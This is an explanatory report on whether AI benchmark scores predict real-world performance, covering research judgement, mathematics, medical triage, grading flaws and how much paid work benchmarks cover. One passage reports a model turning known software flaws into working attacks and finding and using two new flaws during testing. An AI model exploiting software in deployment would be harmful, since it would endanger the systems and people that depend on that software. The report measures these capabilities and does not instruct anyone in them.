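Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs. Other human experts would agree on an estimated 77%. To get this estimate, one score for each proposal was drawn at random from researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the first researcher, and the two scores were compared. When one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

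With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points, so the score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The same proposals appear in several pairs, so the true margin is somewhat wider. The gap to the human estimate is probably real, but the benchmark is too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long tasks with tools but scored near 50% on this benchmark, so high scores on those tasks did not predict good judgement of research.

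Some of the failure may come from how the models approached the task. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither people nor models enough resources, such as web search, to form a considered opinion.

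TASTE measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. A stronger criterion would be how the projects turned out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the research that human communities went on to pursue. The agents were better at finding the directions those communities worked on than at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blind comparison, experts also rated the AI proposals below real papers from 2026. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so someone who judged the proposals by how well they read would have overrated them.

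### Mathematics

In mathematics, high test scores predicted success on real problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that mathematicians wrote with final answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, up from 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also published two new results about prime numbers that Astra had helped prove.

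One result concerns how close together primes can be, however far one goes along the number line. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and the new proof lowers it to 186. The other result concerns unusually large gaps between primes, and improves part of a formula that had not changed for over 80 years.

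In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned it on 21 November as a claimed proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The same day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is less direct evidence that test scores predict real performance than the results on prime gaps. OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 88% on Tier 4, but that may not be the version that worked on the proof.

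The benchmark problems and the open problems both start from a precise statement that contains everything the solver needs to know, and both have answers that are either right or wrong. But somebody has already solved every benchmark problem, whereas an open problem may be out of reach. Solving an open problem also requires a complete proof instead of just a final answer. People chose the open problems and guided some of the work, while a model gets no help on a benchmark.

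The successes don't show how often a model succeeds on open problems, because companies have little reason to publish failed attempts. A model that scores 98% could solve one open problem in ten or one in a thousand. The success rate matters less to mathematicians than it would to patients, because mathematicians can discard any number of failed proofs and keep the one that passes the check. The same is true of the user who runs a model ten times and can recognise a correct answer.

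Computer security shows a similar pattern, though the scores themselves were misleading. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. The original test ranked the models correctly but greatly understated the gap between them. During the second test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so its ability extended to real software.

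### Where the gaps come from

Mathematics avoids most of the problems that made scores misleading in software and medicine.

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, and the program may check only part of what users want. SWE-bench's tests check whether code works in certain cases, but a maintainer also has to be able to read and extend it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which even an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline test. This can happen when the agent should refuse a customer's request and the grader checks only that the booking hasn't changed. In mathematics, by contrast, a complete proof is what the user wants, and a computer can check it.

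**Missing context.** A test item usually contains the information needed to answer it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a ready-made medical case and what a patient first types. Whoever wrote the case has already selected the relevant symptoms, but much of a doctor's skill lies in finding out what they are. A model working on software has a similar problem, because maintainers know many project conventions that they haven't written down.

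An unnatural format can also make a score too low. In a partial replication of an earlier study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts with messages like those a patient might send. Five models gave the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the exam format and 70.1% with the natural messages. The study used only 17 scenarios, but it suggests that real use is not always harder than the test.

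Testing with real users is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. Caban describes a study that compared simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. The simulations made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also unrealistic, since they were more consistent than people and better at passing on what they knew.

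Caban proposes that losses at each stage of an evaluation multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a tester wants to measure, the simulated users 80% and the grader 75%, the final score preserves at most

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42, or 42%.

He calls this a heuristic, and it is best to treat it as one, because nobody can measure these percentages on a common scale and errors at different stages could partly cancel out. The heuristic is still a good reason not to assume that three fairly good components make a fairly good test.

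**Unequal costs of error.** Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. Suppose 5 in 100 users have an emergency and the other 95 can stay at home. With those error rates, the chatbot would give the right advice to about 36 users. A chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would be right for 95, but it would miss every emergency. Evaluators should report the two kinds of error separately and give more weight to advice that is not urgent enough, because it could kill someone.

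It also matters whether users can tell when a mistake is likely. Prunty and colleagues argue that a company can more easily use a system that fails on a recognisable kind of task than a more accurate one whose failures are unpredictable. The company can send those tasks to a person, whereas it has to check everything the unpredictable system does. Rating what each task demands is one way to find out which kind of system a company has.

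### How much paid work do benchmarks cover?

Even a benchmark that predicts real performance well can do so only for the work it includes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with the work people do in 1,016 US occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on programming, but 92.4% of employment is in other fields, according to the project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*.

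The mismatch is also large in dollar terms. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter's summary of the study, reports that American employers pay about $564 billion a year to people in computing and mathematical jobs, $870 billion to office and administrative staff, and $1,326 billion to managers.

GDPval had the widest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of activities and 85.4% of skills. A model could therefore get full marks on all of them and still be untested on 43.5% of work activities. The true gap is probably larger, because a benchmark can cover an activity with only a few tasks that are much simpler than the actual work.

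The skills figure is higher because the same skill appears in many jobs. But a test of a skill may not predict success in every job that uses it. In the medical study, the models clearly had the knowledge, but their users didn't benefit from it.

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, presents a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The tasks are based on the work of experienced professionals and limited to digital knowledge work, so they include an engineer's report but not a visit to the building site. The benchmark comes from OpenAI, which sells models for this kind of work.

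Companies that supply data to AI developers also have a stake in benchmark results. Mercor, which investors valued at $10 billion, connects experts in hundreds of fields with AI labs and publishes its own benchmarks of professional work, called APEX. If a benchmark shows that models are weak in law or medicine, labs have a reason to pay for more lawyers and doctors, whom Mercor supplies. This doesn't make its results wrong, and its access to so many professionals leaves it well placed to write realistic tasks. But buyers should check whether anyone without a stake in the result has compared the scores with work that a client accepted.
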